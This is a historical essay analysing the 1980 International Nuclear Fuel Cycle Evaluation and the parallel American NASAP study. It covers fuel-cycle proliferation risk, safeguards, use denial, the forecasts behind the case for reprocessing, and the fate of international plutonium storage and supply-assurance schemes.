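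One item on their list, a means for an inspector to disable the plant deliberately, is aimed at the plant's owner. The U.S. Department of Energy called this "use denial". It would put a plant out of action for an extended period if the host government tried to seize it, and it would need an elaborate command and communication system. The department considered the idea to be at a very early stage and said the main difficulty was finding techniques that the plant's operator would accept. Operators would have reason to object, because such a system could disable a plant by accident or be used in a political quarrel that has nothing to do with weapons.

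Battelle Pacific Northwest Labs' *Proliferation resistance design of a plutonium cycle* works this idea out for an entire installation. Battelle, a contractor to the Energy Department, took an imagined International Fuel Service Center and asked how its designers could make it resist a takeover by the host country. The study considers alternative processes, the coupling of neighbouring plants, the layout and maintenance of equipment, and the control and monitoring of the process. It concludes that use denial could buy time for other governments to respond, and that the presence of multinational staff would help. It also finds passive forms of denial more acceptable than active ones. (Roughly, passive denial is a matter of how the plant is built, while active denial needs somebody to set it off.)

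Its cost estimates are surprisingly low. Battelle compared a centre run as a national facility with versions that had minimum and maximum multinational involvement. The extra design work came to less than 2 per cent of the total cost of a centre without these features, and the extra equipment to less than another 2 per cent. Staff costs rose by less than 10 per cent with the fullest international presence. Nobody had built such a plant, so the estimates deserve some caution, but even if they were several times too low, money would not be the main obstacle.

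The obstacle to active denial would be getting governments to consent to it. Battelle found that its acceptability depended heavily on sovereignty, economics and how far a country relied on the centre for its energy. A government that joined would be giving foreigners the power to shut down part of its fuel supply, and it would want to know who could use that power and on what grounds. Battelle required use denial to be "nonprejudicial" and to balance the interests of the governments and companies that the centre served, which plant design could not ensure.

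## What the final report of February 1980 concluded

INFCE's final conference met in Vienna in February 1980 to consider nine volumes, one from each working group and a summary. IAEA's *INFCE summary volume* (1980) contains the verdict, in a "Summary and Overview" written by the 22 co-chairs. Two official digests of that text followed. Hanrahan wrote one a month later for the US nuclear regulators, after people had begun to claim that Washington now agreed with whatever INFCE had said in favour of reprocessing. The Commission of the European Communities wrote the other for its member governments, several of which wanted to reprocess. The digests agree on most of the substance but differ in emphasis, and the Commission adds its own opinions.

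The conference also issued a communiqué, most of which Skjoldebrand reprints. The participants noted that the groups had presented their reports "without separate or dissenting views", and added that this did not mean every member agreed with every word. They made no policy recommendations, sent the reports to governments and dissolved the working groups.

The communiqué ends with a list of views that the findings had "strengthened". One was that governments could and should take effective measures against proliferation without jeopardising energy supplies or the development of nuclear power. The participants had already said they were convinced of this, in nearly the same words, in October 1977, before the work began. The communiqué is therefore a poor guide to what they learned from two years of study, and the overview is a much better one.

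### A political decision, and the help that civilian plants give

According to the Commission of the European Communities, INFCE's participants assessed how far misuse of the fuel cycle would help a government carry out a political decision to build nuclear weapons. They took the decision as given. A government makes it mainly for reasons of national security, so a new reactor design will not change its mind. The design can at most change how useful its civilian plants are once it has decided.

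The participants thought that civilian nuclear power was neither the easiest nor the most economical way to make nuclear weapons. A reactor built for that purpose yields plutonium better suited to weapons, and using it does not disrupt the electricity supply.

The record mostly supports them. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), by an independent expert group, concludes that states that wanted nuclear weapons "have gone straight for them" with dedicated programmes. It adds that in a few cases, where controls were inadequate, the civilian fuel cycle did support a weapons programme.

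Shortly before the Vienna conference, President Carter's secretary of state and his special representative on non-proliferation made a similar concession in a secret memorandum to him, *Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond*. Vance and Smith (1980) argued that nothing Washington could do about the fuel cycles of its advanced industrial allies would much affect their ability to make weapons.

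The finding concerns the best route to weapons for a government starting from nothing. A government that already owns a reprocessing plant has paid for it and trained the staff, so its cheapest route may well run through the plant. INFCE could therefore hold that civilian power was a poor route to weapons and still see good reason to look for the parts of it that would help a weapons program most.

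### The sensitive points

The participants thought identifying these places was more useful than grading whole fuel cycles. Their findings are set out in the order the fuel moves, from factory to storage.

A state cannot make a weapon from fresh low-enriched or medium-enriched uranium fuel without enriching it further, so the Commission of the European Communities lists fresh fuel as sensitive only where it contains highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Fresh fuel is therefore of little concern at an ordinary light-water reactor but of considerable concern at a breeder or at a research reactor that runs on highly enriched uranium.

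**Enrichment.** Most enrichment plants made low-enriched fuel, and INFCE thought the main danger was that a state would divert that fuel to a second plant for further enrichment. Converting the first plant to make highly enriched uranium was, in Hanrahan's words, "extremely difficult to achieve". That description fits a gaseous diffusion plant, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers and is slow to settle into a new pattern of operation, but not a centrifuge plant, where the operator need only feed the product back in. Hanrahan lists centrifuges among the technologies that INFCE already considered well established, so the finding was weakest for a technology that more countries were likely to acquire.

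**Reactors.** INFCE was less concerned about fuel inside an operating reactor than about the rest of the cycle, and its most important finding on reactors concerned the once-through cycle as a whole. Hanrahan reports its finding that present thermal reactors (those that slow their neutrons down, as light-water and heavy-water reactors do) can be adequately resistant to proliferation in once-through use, "at least in the short and medium term", if appropriate safeguards apply to enrichment, fuel fabrication and the storage of irradiated fuel. This was as close as INFCE came to endorsing Carter's preferred cycle. The safeguards it required all apply outside the reactor, and a country with power stations but no enrichment plant depends on safeguards in another country for part of that assurance.

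The time limit mattered to supporters of breeders. Working Group 5, which studied breeders, estimated that the risk of diversion from their fuel cycle posed no greater difficulties than the risk from light-water reactors that recycle plutonium, which is unsurprising because both cycles separate plutonium. The group also said that, in the long term, the breeder cycle was no worse than even the once-through cycle. The likely reason is that spent fuel gradually loses the radiation that protects it, so a country that stores it for many decades ends up with a large stock of plutonium that is easier to extract than it was at the start.

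INFCE counted the high radiation of spent fuel as an important barrier. Working Group 6 judged existing laws and institutions adequate to minimise the proliferation risk of managing spent fuel. It also found that no international legal framework guaranteed states access to their spent fuel or help in managing it. A country whose storage ponds were filling up could have a practical reason to send its fuel for reprocessing even with no particular use for the plutonium.

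The two digests appear to disagree about whether disposal is sensitive. Hanrahan reports that INFCE did not consider waste disposal sensitive, whereas the Commission lists the disposal of spent fuel as a sensitive point. Both are probably right, because reprocessing removes nearly all the plutonium from the waste, while spent fuel is buried with its plutonium still in it.

**Reprocessing, plutonium storage and mixed-oxide fuel.** The INFCE participants said that if reprocessing developed, it would be necessary to adopt the best technical, safeguards and institutional measures against diversion. This wording left each government free to decide whether to reprocess, and the participants did not specify how good the measures had to be before a plant could go ahead.

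### Why INFCE refused to rank the fuel cycles

According to the Commission of the European Communities, the participants concluded from these findings that no fuel cycle is entirely free of proliferation risk and that none is in itself incompatible with non-proliferation. The first conclusion was unwelcome to those who hoped engineers could simply adopt a safe cycle, and the second to those who wanted to rule out plutonium.

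INFCE also declined to rank the fuel cycles by proliferation risk. According to the Commission, INFCE held that no single judgement about the relative risks could be valid both at the time and in the future, for several reasons. The cycles were at different stages of development, so a comparison would set working plants against paper designs. Countries also had different amounts of the cycle on their own territory. Two states may both have a once-through cycle, for example, but one with its own enrichment plant and thirty years of spent fuel in storage is much better placed to make a weapon than one that imports low-enriched fuel and sends its spent fuel abroad. Finally, safeguards, institutions and technology would all continue to change, and these changes might improve one cycle more than another.

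The Commission therefore concluded that any ranking of the sensitive points by risk would be arbitrary. It said the same of comparisons between uranium–plutonium cycles, with or without recycling, and thorium cycles. Governments would have to weigh the range of possible judgements about proliferation against cost, safety and energy strategy.

Their different energy needs were another reason for them to reach different answers. Hanrahan reports that INFCE expected the non-communist world to have between 850 and 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000 and to need about 117,000 to 208,000 short tons of uranium oxide a year. Under the best conditions, mines might produce 143,000 to 156,000 tons a year in the 1990s, but only 26,000 by 2025 as known deposits ran out. Uranium companies would probably meet demand until the end of the century if they explored and invested enough. After that, a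 country without uranium had reason to want breeders, which get far more energy from each ton.

That argument depended heavily on the forecast. Hanrahan notes that the US Energy Department's projection for 2000 was only 550 to 750 gigawatts, about a third lower, and slower growth would make uranium last longer and plutonium less urgent. INFCE's cost findings gave no strong reason to hurry either. Recycling plutonium in light-water reactors would bring a small economic advantage at best. Breeders might eventually bring a considerable one if their costs came down, but developing them carried a substantial economic penalty in the early stages. INFCE also found that spent fuel could be stored safely for long periods and that disposing of it without reprocessing looked realistic. A country could therefore wait, though INFCE did not advise any country to do so.

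In an article on INFCE's technical outcome, Farinelli similarly concluded that countries could start from the same data and choose very different options, depending on local conditions and national priorities. He found that, at least within the time available, no really new strategy had emerged that was particularly desirable for both proliferation resistance and resource use.

INFCE's refusal to rank fuel cycles by proliferation resistance is easier to defend over fifty years than for any one year, since a ranking could hold in 1980 without holding permanently. NASAP, the parallel American study, concluded that the light-water cycle with stored spent fuel was more resistant to proliferation than any cycle that used highly enriched uranium or pure plutonium. Hanrahan told the regulators that INFCE's conclusions on reprocessing and spent fuel were "not at variance" with NASAP's. He was right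 on this point if NASAP was describing the plants of 1980 and INFCE was declining to predict how every country's plants would compare in 2010.

### Why technical measures came last

INFCE's best-known conclusion, as Hanrahan summarises it, is that technical measures can do a great deal to prevent theft but have "only a limited influence" on whether more states get the bomb. The American assessments of the individual techniques had already given the reason, which is that a government controls the plant and can undo changes that would defeat a thief. The changes may still delay the government or expose what it is doing, which is presumably why INFCE called their influence limited and did not dismiss it.

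The Commission of the European Communities adds that protection against terrorists, the area where technical measures work best, was and should remain mainly a national responsibility, a point that summaries of the verdict often omit. INFCE found these measures least useful against the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, the danger that had led to the evaluation. According to the Commission, INFCE also concluded that the American attempt to develop radically new fuel cycles was not at all likely to produce the hoped-for results, because new technical processes could contribute only in a limited way to non-proliferation. The Commission lists this harsher conclusion among INFCE's main results, but Hanrahan's summary omits it. The conclusion is not an argument against using the same techniques to protect plutonium from theft.

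INFCE judged safeguards more important than technical measures. Hanrahan gives no argument for this ranking, but it follows from the reasoning about control. If a government can undo a technical measure, much depends on whether inspectors notice in time. The favourable finding on the once-through cycle was also conditional on safeguards.

According to the Commission, the participants found no significant problems with the methods inspectors used at existing plants, but wanted substantial additional effort and better methods for enrichment, industrial-scale reprocessing and mixed-oxide fuel factories. They also wanted designers to take inspectors' needs into account from the beginning. The favourable judgement on existing plants covered mostly the easier cases, because the largest plants handling weapons-usable material were still outside the inspection system.

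The report put institutional measures first, though the two digests describe this differently. Hanrahan calls them "potentially more important than technical measures" and does not compare them with safeguards. The Commission ranks all three by importance and effectiveness, with institutional measures first, safeguards second and technical measures third. The three-way ranking that people associate with INFCE therefore rests on the Commission's account.

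There is a good argument for putting institutions ahead of technical changes. If the danger is that a government will misuse a plant it controls, giving other governments a share of the control addresses that danger directly. A reliable foreign supplier of fuel services may also remove a country's reason to build the plant. But the Commission reports that INFCE favoured institutions partly because some would also help with security of supply, economics, the use of resources and the environment. These benefits are not evidence that a multinational plant stops proliferation better than an inspector does. Hanrahan's "potentially" is also an important qualification, because INFCE knew in detail what was wrong with co-processing and spiking but was comparing them with institutions that mostly did not exist yet.

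### The institutions proposed and the doubts about them

The plan for plutonium was international storage. The IAEA's statute already allowed the agency to supervise the storage and release of plutonium, and a group of experts had been developing a scheme since 1978. In the version that Vance and Smith recommended to Carter, international oversight would begin when a reprocessing plant separated the plutonium and continue until a reactor irradiated it. Countries would also commit their surplus plutonium to the scheme. This would stop a government from quietly building up a national stock, though it would not make the material any less usable.

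INFCE favoured having as few reprocessing and fuel plants as possible, preferably built as multinational ventures and grouped in fuel-cycle centres. Hanrahan reports that regional centres might eventually develop. INFCE made a similar recommendation for enrichment. Its participants were cautious about the centres, however. The Commission of the European Communities quotes their view that including reactors would raise problems of safety, environmental impact, public acceptance and land, so grouping only the reprocessing and fabrication plants might be more attractive.

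INFCE had more serious doubts about joint ownership. It warned that multinational ventures would be difficult to set up and run, and that they could increase the transfer of sensitive technology. Engineers who help operate a shared reprocessing plant learn how to build one, so a country that joins a venture instead of building its own plant may leave ten years later better able to build one. The IAEA had already encountered this problem in a 1975–77 study of regional centres. According to an IAEA expert group in 2005, the study found the idea technically valid but predicted difficulties with technology transfer, physical protection and possible obstruction by the host country.

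The size of this risk depends on how the partners divide the work. The 2005 group contrasts two enrichment companies that already existed when INFCE reported. Eurodif enriched uranium only in France and supplied it to partners who had helped pay for the plant, so they received fuel without the technology. Urenco, owned by British, Dutch and German interests, was shared more fully and relied on close oversight of its technology and staff. Eurodif's arrangement does more to contain knowledge, but it leaves the partners dependent on the host, which a country worried about its supply wants to avoid.

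INFCE thought that international schemes for managing spent fuel might help some countries with storage, and so reduce the pressure to reprocess. But it questioned how many countries would be willing to offer sites and accept the international conditions attached. The Commission's account concludes that national stores would be the most realistic solution for the near future.

The proposals for fuel supply were meant to make national enrichment and reprocessing plants less necessary. Hanrahan describes two back-up arrangements. Electricity companies could lend or swap uranium from their stocks through a "Uranium Emergency Safety Network". An International Nuclear Fuel Bank, made up of supplier and consumer states, would hold natural and low-enriched uranium, or claims to it. It could release fuel to a country whose supplies had been cut off by a default on a contract, unless the country had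 caused the default by breaking its non-proliferation undertakings. Hanrahan also lists an International Nuclear Fuel Authority, whose nature was "not yet clear". INFCE did not examine in depth how governments could carry out the supply measures.

The market had worked satisfactorily and few governments had interrupted supplies, but buyers worried that a supplier government would change the conditions after they had signed a contract and built a reactor. INFCE made less progress on this issue than on any technical one. According to the Commission, INFCE recorded two positions. Suppliers would not deliver fuel on terms they thought inadequate for non-proliferation. Consumers shared the concern about proliferation, but insisted that suppliers not apply new conditions to existing contracts unless both governments agreed.

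INFCE suggested more uniform and predictable export controls. A supplier with the right to approve or refuse reprocessing should, as far as possible, set its criteria before signing a long-term contract. INFCE also proposed guarantees that supplies would continue while governments renegotiated their terms. Common practices might later develop into joint declarations, codes of practice or a multilateral agreement, but the participants had not agreed on the common conditions.

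## Whether the verdict was a technical finding or a political compromise

INFCE's verdict was that no fuel cycle is proof against proliferation and that nobody can usefully rank the cycles by the risk they carry. People often merge these two claims, but the second does not follow from the first. Every cycle could be open to misuse, yet some may be harder to misuse than others.

Almost everyone accepted the first claim, and in 1980 American and European officials and some of the fiercest critics of nuclear power all said something close to it. They disagreed about the second, and NASAP, the American study that ran alongside INFCE, shows why.

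### The parallel American study

NASAP began in late 1976, and the government reshaped it in 1977 to fit Carter's April policy statement. Its results appeared in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Proliferation and Civilian Nuclear Power* (1980). Laboratories, companies, universities and research institutes prepared more than 50 studies for it. The outside panel that reviewed the work included Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, which had proposed CIVEX, and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. These people were unlikely to agree, and the department took sole responsibility for the text and warned readers not to treat it as a consensus of the contributors.

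NASAP's central question was how easy it would be for someone to decide to abuse a nuclear power system, or to carry out that decision. The analysts traced the steps a state or group could take to get weapons-usable material from each system, and judged them by the resources and time required and the risk of detection. They then compared each system with the light-water reactor on a once-through cycle with its spent fuel in interim storage. They chose this benchmark because it was the most widely used system, and said that this did not make its own risk acceptable. The National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) still used the once-through cycle as the standard of comparison.

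The analysts studied three groups of reactors. Light-water and heavy-water reactors were already commercial. High-temperature gas-cooled reactors, light-water breeders and two kinds of fast breeder had large development programmes. Others, such as molten-salt reactors and reactors driven by particle accelerators, were still concepts. To assess proliferation resistance, the analysts grouped the fuel cycles into once-through, recycle and fast-breeder systems and looked at research reactors separately.

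They did not rank the fuel cycles. In 1977 some of them had tried to combine the factors in a formula that would give each cycle a single risk index, but the inputs were too subjective. The final report discusses the factors in words and says they do not lend themselves to quantitative rankings. NASAP and INFCE agreed to this extent.

But NASAP also found that fuel cycles "can differ significantly in their degree of resistance to abuse", and it ranked the once-through light-water cycle above any that used highly enriched uranium or pure plutonium. Because the once-through cycle never contains material directly usable in weapons, a state that wants such material must misuse an enrichment plant, build its own, or build a plant to reprocess the spent fuel.

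NASAP was less reassuring about enrichment than INFCE, which had called converting a plant extremely difficult, so NASAP did not simply favor the fuel cycle that Washington preferred. The U.S. Department of Energy thought an operator could produce weapons-usable uranium within months by running a diffusion plant outside its normal conditions, or within weeks by devoting a centrifuge plant's whole capacity to the task.

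### Why the two studies diverged

The studies shared much of their evidence. NASAP drew on INFCE's work, and its assessment factors were the basis for the American contributions to INFCE's working groups. Their conclusions differed mostly because they addressed different questions.

INFCE took a government's decision to build weapons as given. The NASAP report agreed that the decision was basically political, but argued that a government might reach it through steps that each had a plausible civilian purpose. A country that recycles plutonium can come within weeks of a weapon without doing anything openly military, whereas a country with only power stations has to build a suspicious plant first, which gives other governments time to notice and object. On this view, the fuel cycle affects whether a government decides to build weapons as well as how quickly it can do so.

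This disagreement is about how governments behave, so measurements in a reprocessing plant could not have settled it. NASAP's main example was Pakistan. According to a press report that the department cited, the deposed leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had said he planned to use a safeguarded reprocessing plant to acquire a weapons capability. If accurate, that report supports NASAP. But the department also cited reports that Pakistan was trying to build a secret enrichment plant, which fits INFCE's picture of a determined state at least as well.

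NASAP also counted "subnational" groups among the possible proliferators, whereas INFCE kept theft separate. Because spent fuel is so hard to steal, the difference between recycling and once-through use is bigger when a study considers thieves as well as governments. This effect shows in NASAP's remark, quoted by Hanrahan, that recycle systems were vulnerable to "a wide range of threats" and once-through cycles to "only the most sophisticated" ones.

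One of INFCE's reasons for refusing to rank fuel cycles was that some countries have more of the cycle on their own territory than others. NASAP dealt with this by assessing each cycle twice, once for a country that has only reactors and spent-fuel stores and buys other services abroad, and once for a country that has every plant itself. INFCE could have made the same kind of conditional comparison. Its decision not to looks at least partly political, since a group that included Japan, France and the United States could hardly have agreed on the result.

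### How Washington and Brussels read the result

By November 1979 American officials had a fair idea of what INFCE would conclude. The *INFCE Status Report*, an internal document now among Carter's papers, sets out a balance sheet, which it describes as the conventional view in the American bureaucracy working on INFCE.

| Gains for the United States | Losses for the United States |
|---|---|
| Recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors has only marginal economic advantages | Greatly exaggerated forecasts of nuclear growth |
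| Developing countries have less need of reprocessing and breeders | Future uranium supplies seriously underestimated |
| Disposal of spent fuel is feasible, and reprocessing brings no advantage for waste | A strong economic case for the breeder |
| Agreement to lower the enrichment of research-reactor fuel | Risks of plutonium recycling and breeders played down |
| | Safeguards and vague institutional measures treated as an adequate answer |

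The document criticizes INFCE for coming "close to saying all fuel cycles are equal" on the risks of plutonium. INFCE said only that it could not compare them in the abstract, but the criticism is fair about the effect, because a reader who learns that every cycle has risks and that nobody can compare them has no reason to prefer one.

European officials also judged INFCE by what their side had gained or lost, although the participants had agreed that the technical study was not a negotiation. The Commission of the European Communities concluded that the results had "by and large" confirmed the Community's position, which was to keep open the option of recycling plutonium in both ordinary and fast reactors. That position came from papers the Commission had written in 1977, and the member governments approved it on 18 February 1980, a week before INFCE's final conference. The Commission also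 wanted the Community to defend each country's free choice of technology in later negotiations, provided the country met its non-proliferation obligations.

Both sides finished roughly where they had started. The United States deferred reprocessing in April 1977 and then ran a study that favoured the once-through cycle. The Community, which had supported reprocessing in 1977, concluded that INFCE justified it. The British government was more careful. Hansard (1980) records that when an MP asked whether INFCE had vindicated Britain's stand on reprocessing, the minister, Norman Lamont, replied only that the government would consider the findings.

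At the final plenary, Ambassador Gerard Smith, Carter's special representative on non-proliferation, said he did not wish to imply that the United States or any other nation agreed with every statement in the report. He added that his government still believed it "can prudently defer moves implying a commitment to a 'plutonium economy'". Hanrahan quoted both remarks in a draft reply for the nuclear regulators to use, and described the working groups' reports there as "products of consensus" that reflect a wide range of judgements.

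The overview's wording accommodates disagreement. It plays down the economic advantage of recycling in light-water reactors, but adds that some countries value recycling for energy independence. It presents the favourable view of breeders as Working Group 5's estimate, leaving the other participants free to disagree. The Commission praised INFCE for reflecting the points of view of different countries "in a balanced fashion", praise that suits a negotiated text.

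Some findings are reliable even though governments agreed the text by consensus, and the most trustworthy are probably those that a government accepted against its own interest. Japan and Britain, which co-chaired the group on reprocessing, both wanted to reprocess, yet the group found little economic gain in recycling plutonium through ordinary reactors. The United States had proposed the evaluation partly to find better fuel cycles, but it accepted that technical measures could do little to stop a determined state. The refusal to rank fuel cycles is weaker evidence of a technical judgement, because every government could accept it without changing its nuclear programme.

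### The forecasts and the case for reprocessing

The economic argument for reprocessing and breeders rested on a forecast of nuclear growth that proved far too high. INFCE expected the non-communist countries alone to have 850 to 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, and the US Energy Department expected 550 to 750. The actual capacity of the whole world that year was only about 350 gigawatts.

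The direction was already clear in 1980, though nobody could have known the exact outcome. The U.S. Department of Energy listed successive forecasts of 1990 nuclear capacity for the United States and for the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), mostly rich market economies.

| Year of forecast | United States in 1990 (gigawatts) | OECD in 1990, including the United States (gigawatts) |
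|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 285–470 | 774–890 |
| 1976 | 190–250 | – |
| 1977 | – | 459–640 |
| 1978 | 157–192 | 328–412 |
| 1979 | 142–171 | 281–343 |
| 1980 | 129–155 | 263–327 |

The OECD forecast fell by almost two-thirds in five years. The 1978 figure for the OECD came from INFCE's own forecasting subgroup and was out of date before INFCE reported. INFCE based its projections partly on national estimates, and a government defending a large reactor programme is unlikely to predict that the programme will fail.

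NASAP also overestimated nuclear growth. Most of its analyses used 1978 forecasts of 255 to 395 gigawatts of U.S. nuclear capacity in 2000, but the actual figure was about 100. The Department of Energy kept those forecasts because they were the latest to cover the long term, although by the time the study came out it had published lower ones for the years up to 2000. Countries that wanted plutonium were therefore not the only ones to make this mistake.

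INFCE's own uranium figures give a rough idea of how much the error strengthened the case for reprocessing. Scaled down to 350 gigawatts, its estimate of demand in 2000 falls from 117,000–208,000 short tons of uranium oxide a year to about 50,000–60,000. The calculation is crude because demand also depends on the type of reactor and how it is run. But Hanrahan reports that production capability was already about 50,700 short tons in 1978 and could reach 117,000 by 1985. Even if the scaled figure is much too low, the world was not going to run short of uranium by 2000, and a country could have put off breeders for decades without a fuel shortage.

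The error matters for proliferation too. *Nuclear proliferation and nuclear power*, a review of both studies from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, identifies limits on uranium as the main force driving countries towards less proliferation-resistant fuel cycles. If that is right, INFCE exaggerated the pressure to adopt plutonium by exaggerating the growth of nuclear power.

Still, a country with no uranium mines may want to reprocess even when uranium is cheap and plentiful, because it fears an embargo. The forecast also does not affect the finding that no fuel cycle is proof against proliferation, which would hold even if the world had only ten reactors.

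### Whether plutonium from power reactors will make a bomb

How much a recycled fuel cycle helps a state build weapons also depends on the quality of the plutonium. Fuel that stays in a power reactor for years builds up heavier plutonium isotopes, some of which give off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early, so weapon-makers prefer plutonium that contains little of them. Supporters of reprocessing argued that "reactor-grade" plutonium would give weak, unreliable explosions and endanger the people who worked with it, so a sensible government would make better material in a reactor built for the purpose.

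INFCE had called this plutonium unattractive to weapon-makers, while the US government had called it usable. NASAP took a middle position, accepting that an independent military programme would probably avoid it but adding that it might be used in certain circumstances. NASAP classed all plutonium as weapons-usable, whatever its isotopic composition.

"Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs" (Lovins, Lovins and Ross, 1980), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, went much further. It claimed that governments, and even some subnational groups, could make reactor-grade plutonium into bombs as powerful and predictable as any made from weapons-grade material, though it conceded that this would require a more sophisticated design. The claim relied on an analysis of the physics that Amory Lovins, the British representative of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, had just published in *Nature*. The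 article also pointed out that an operator can run a power reactor to produce modest amounts of better plutonium.

Much of the dispute is over whether less pure plutonium is "unattractive" for weapons, as INFCE said, or "usable", and it can be both. A government that is free to choose will want purer material. But a government that already has tonnes of the less pure kind in storage may not want to spend years building a special reactor in view of other governments. Usability is what matters for safeguards, and the American government and its critics agreed on that point, so INFCE's description was true but offered limited reassurance.

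Lovins and colleagues were less careful about the size of the stock. They estimated that the world's power reactors produced some 30 tons of plutonium a year, enough for about 10,000 bombs. By the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg, 30 tons is enough for fewer than 4,000, and most of the plutonium was still in spent fuel.

### The argument for ending nuclear power

Lovins and colleagues thought INFCE had been too lenient on every fuel cycle. They called "broadly correct" its findings that plutonium had no technical fix and that once-through cycles were not necessarily far safer than plutonium cycles. They saw these findings as a reason to reject every fuel cycle, whereas the Commission wanted to keep all the options open on the basis of similar findings.

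Lovins and colleagues argued against the once-through cycle on the grounds that the barriers NASAP relied on were weak. Engineers at Oak Ridge had sketched a small, crude reprocessing plant that a country might build in about a year. Supporters of reprocessing used the sketch to argue that restricting commercial plants was pointless, since any country could build its own. Lovins and colleagues replied that, if so, spent fuel was nearly as dangerous as separated plutonium. They made the same argument about fresh fuel, which they thought simple centrifuges could enrich. They also thought that safeguards could not succeed even in principle, because material accounting at a large reprocessing plant was too imprecise and governments were too reluctant to punish violations.

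NASAP answers the first part of this argument, though it was not written in reply. It focuses on how long a state is exposed after its purpose has become clear. A country that must build a secret plant, even a crude one, risks discovery in a way that a country with a store of plutonium does not. The Oak Ridge design was also untested. On safeguards, the department observed that every weapons programme so far had used materials and plants outside international inspection. That may mean inspection deters states from using inspected plants, or only that they had easier routes, but it does not support the claim that safeguards must fail.

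The positive proposal was to give up nuclear power altogether, and with it nearly all the trade that supports it. Nobody would then have an innocent reason to mine uranium or to buy heavy water and reactor-grade graphite. Anyone who tried would be conspicuous, and suppliers could not claim ignorance. Lovins and colleagues argued that ending nuclear power was a necessary condition for stopping proliferation because it would remove the civilian cover for bomb programs, though they did not claim it would make bombs impossible.

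This argument is stronger than it first appears because it also covers India's research reactor, which would have been hard to justify in a world without a nuclear industry. But the benefit depends on nearly every country giving up its reactors. If a few large countries keep theirs, the trade in uranium and equipment continues and can still disguise a weapons program. A state willing to be conspicuous can also build weapons without that trade. NASAP cites an Office of Technology Assessment estimate that a country could build a small reactor and reprocessing plant, enough for a few weapons a year, in about five years for about $100 million, which many countries could have afforded.

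Lovins and colleagues answered the objection about energy by arguing that nuclear power was of little use. Only about a tenth of the world's oil went to make electricity. They calculated that if nuclear reactors had replaced every oil-fired power station in the OECD overnight in 1975, its oil consumption would have fallen by only 12 per cent. They said efficiency would save more oil, sooner and for less money. This seriously challenged INFCE, which had not compared nuclear power with other energy sources and had declared its faith in nuclear growth before its work began.

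They also believed that governments would hardly need to act, because the market was already ending nuclear power. They called INFCE's growth forecasts "mere wishful thinking", and they were right about the forecasts. But world nuclear capacity still more than doubled between 1980 and 2000. Governments that wanted to follow their advice would have had to close working power stations, which is much harder than not ordering new ones.

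## What became of the institutional measures after 1980

Most of the institutions that INFCE prioritized did not yet exist. The IAEA took up three of them. Expert groups were already working on plutonium storage and on spent fuel, and in June 1980 the agency's Board of Governors created a Committee on Assurances of Supply, open to every member state. *The Annual Report for 1980* (IAEA, 1981) describes progress in both expert groups. Within seven years all three efforts had ended without agreement. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), calls the net result "very modest". He had helped to negotiate the agency's statute and worked there until 1981, so his judgment is unlikely to reflect hostility to the agency.

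### Storing plutonium and spent fuel

An international plutonium store needs rules for release, because a government that deposits plutonium will want to know who can refuse to return it and on what grounds. *Next steps after INFCE*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, predicted that governments would find strict release rules hard to agree on unless an international authority eventually made the decisions. Such an authority would need considerable independence from the governments that created it.

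The expert group on international plutonium storage worked on a single scheme for three years from December 1978. Early in 1982, a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive scheme, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original, as de Montmollin (1983) reports in *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*. Turrentine (1983), of the US arms control agency, wrote in *International Plutonium Storage* that some participants "broke ranks". Late in 1982 the expert group submitted all three versions without recommending any, and governments never set up an international plutonium store.

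According to a 2005 expert review for the IAEA, these efforts failed mainly because governments could not agree which non-proliferation commitments a country should make before taking part. Countries that planned to recycle plutonium also disagreed with those that did not. The first group worried that suppliers would cut off their fuel. This made it awkward to ask them to accept international storage, because plutonium kept as insurance against an embargo is much less useful if other governments can withhold it.

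Countries that supported the talks also limited what they would commit to. Hansard (1982) records a British minister saying that Britain had participated fully but did not expect to store plutonium from reprocessing done elsewhere. The idea still had a small lasting effect. Fischer notes that the main countries producing and using plutonium later agreed to publish figures on their stocks. These figures let other governments see a stockpile growing but give them no say over what happens to it.

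International spent-fuel storage failed because, as INFCE had foreseen, no country wanted to host it. According to Fischer, none showed an interest in storing other countries' spent fuel. There were reports in the 1980s that China had offered to take nuclear waste from West Germany and Brazil at a high price, but apparently nothing came of the offer. By 2005 the only exception was Russia, which was ready to take back fuel it had supplied and might have accepted other fuel too.

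The 2005 group was attracted to leasing, in which the supplier keeps ownership of the fuel and removes it after use, so the customer never builds up a stock of plutonium. But it doubted that the supplier's government could keep its promise to take the fuel back, because its citizens would be accepting waste from electricity used abroad. The group said leasing was pointless without an "ironclad guarantee" of removal.

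### The quarrel over supply

INFCE had recorded two positions on what a supplier could demand in return for a reliable supply of fuel, but had not chosen between them. The Committee on Assurances of Supply took up the question, and Fischer reports that its members were far apart. The main suppliers wanted, at a minimum, safeguards on whatever they sold and on any nuclear material made with it. The United States, Canada, Australia and the Scandinavian countries wanted safeguards on everything nuclear in the buyer's country, including plants that used nothing imported. Importers outside the NPT wanted as few restrictions as possible, and some would have been happy with no safeguards at all. Even some NPT members, which had already accepted full safeguards, resented the 1978 American law for changing the terms of contracts they had signed.

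That resentment affected trade. GAO's *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (1980) found that Washington's claim to a right to approve or refuse reprocessing had helped persuade some countries not to buy American fuel and services. Because other countries could by then enrich uranium too, GAO considered it outdated to rely on American enrichment for influence.

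The committee failed to agree on general principles or emergency supplies, and it suspended its work in 1987. Many members without nuclear power programmes had refused any piecemeal agreement, so the modest emergency arrangements could not go ahead without agreement on the much more contentious principles. In the same year, a United Nations conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation also ended without specific conclusions, after seven years of preparation.

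Changes in the market then removed much of the problem. Countries ordered few new reactors, fuel became plentiful, and by 1995 most countries had no trouble buying it if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Nautilus Institute's *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (1997) says that all the major suppliers accepted this condition at the 1995 NPT conference. Fischer says that China did not, and names India, Israel and Pakistan as the importers that refused it.

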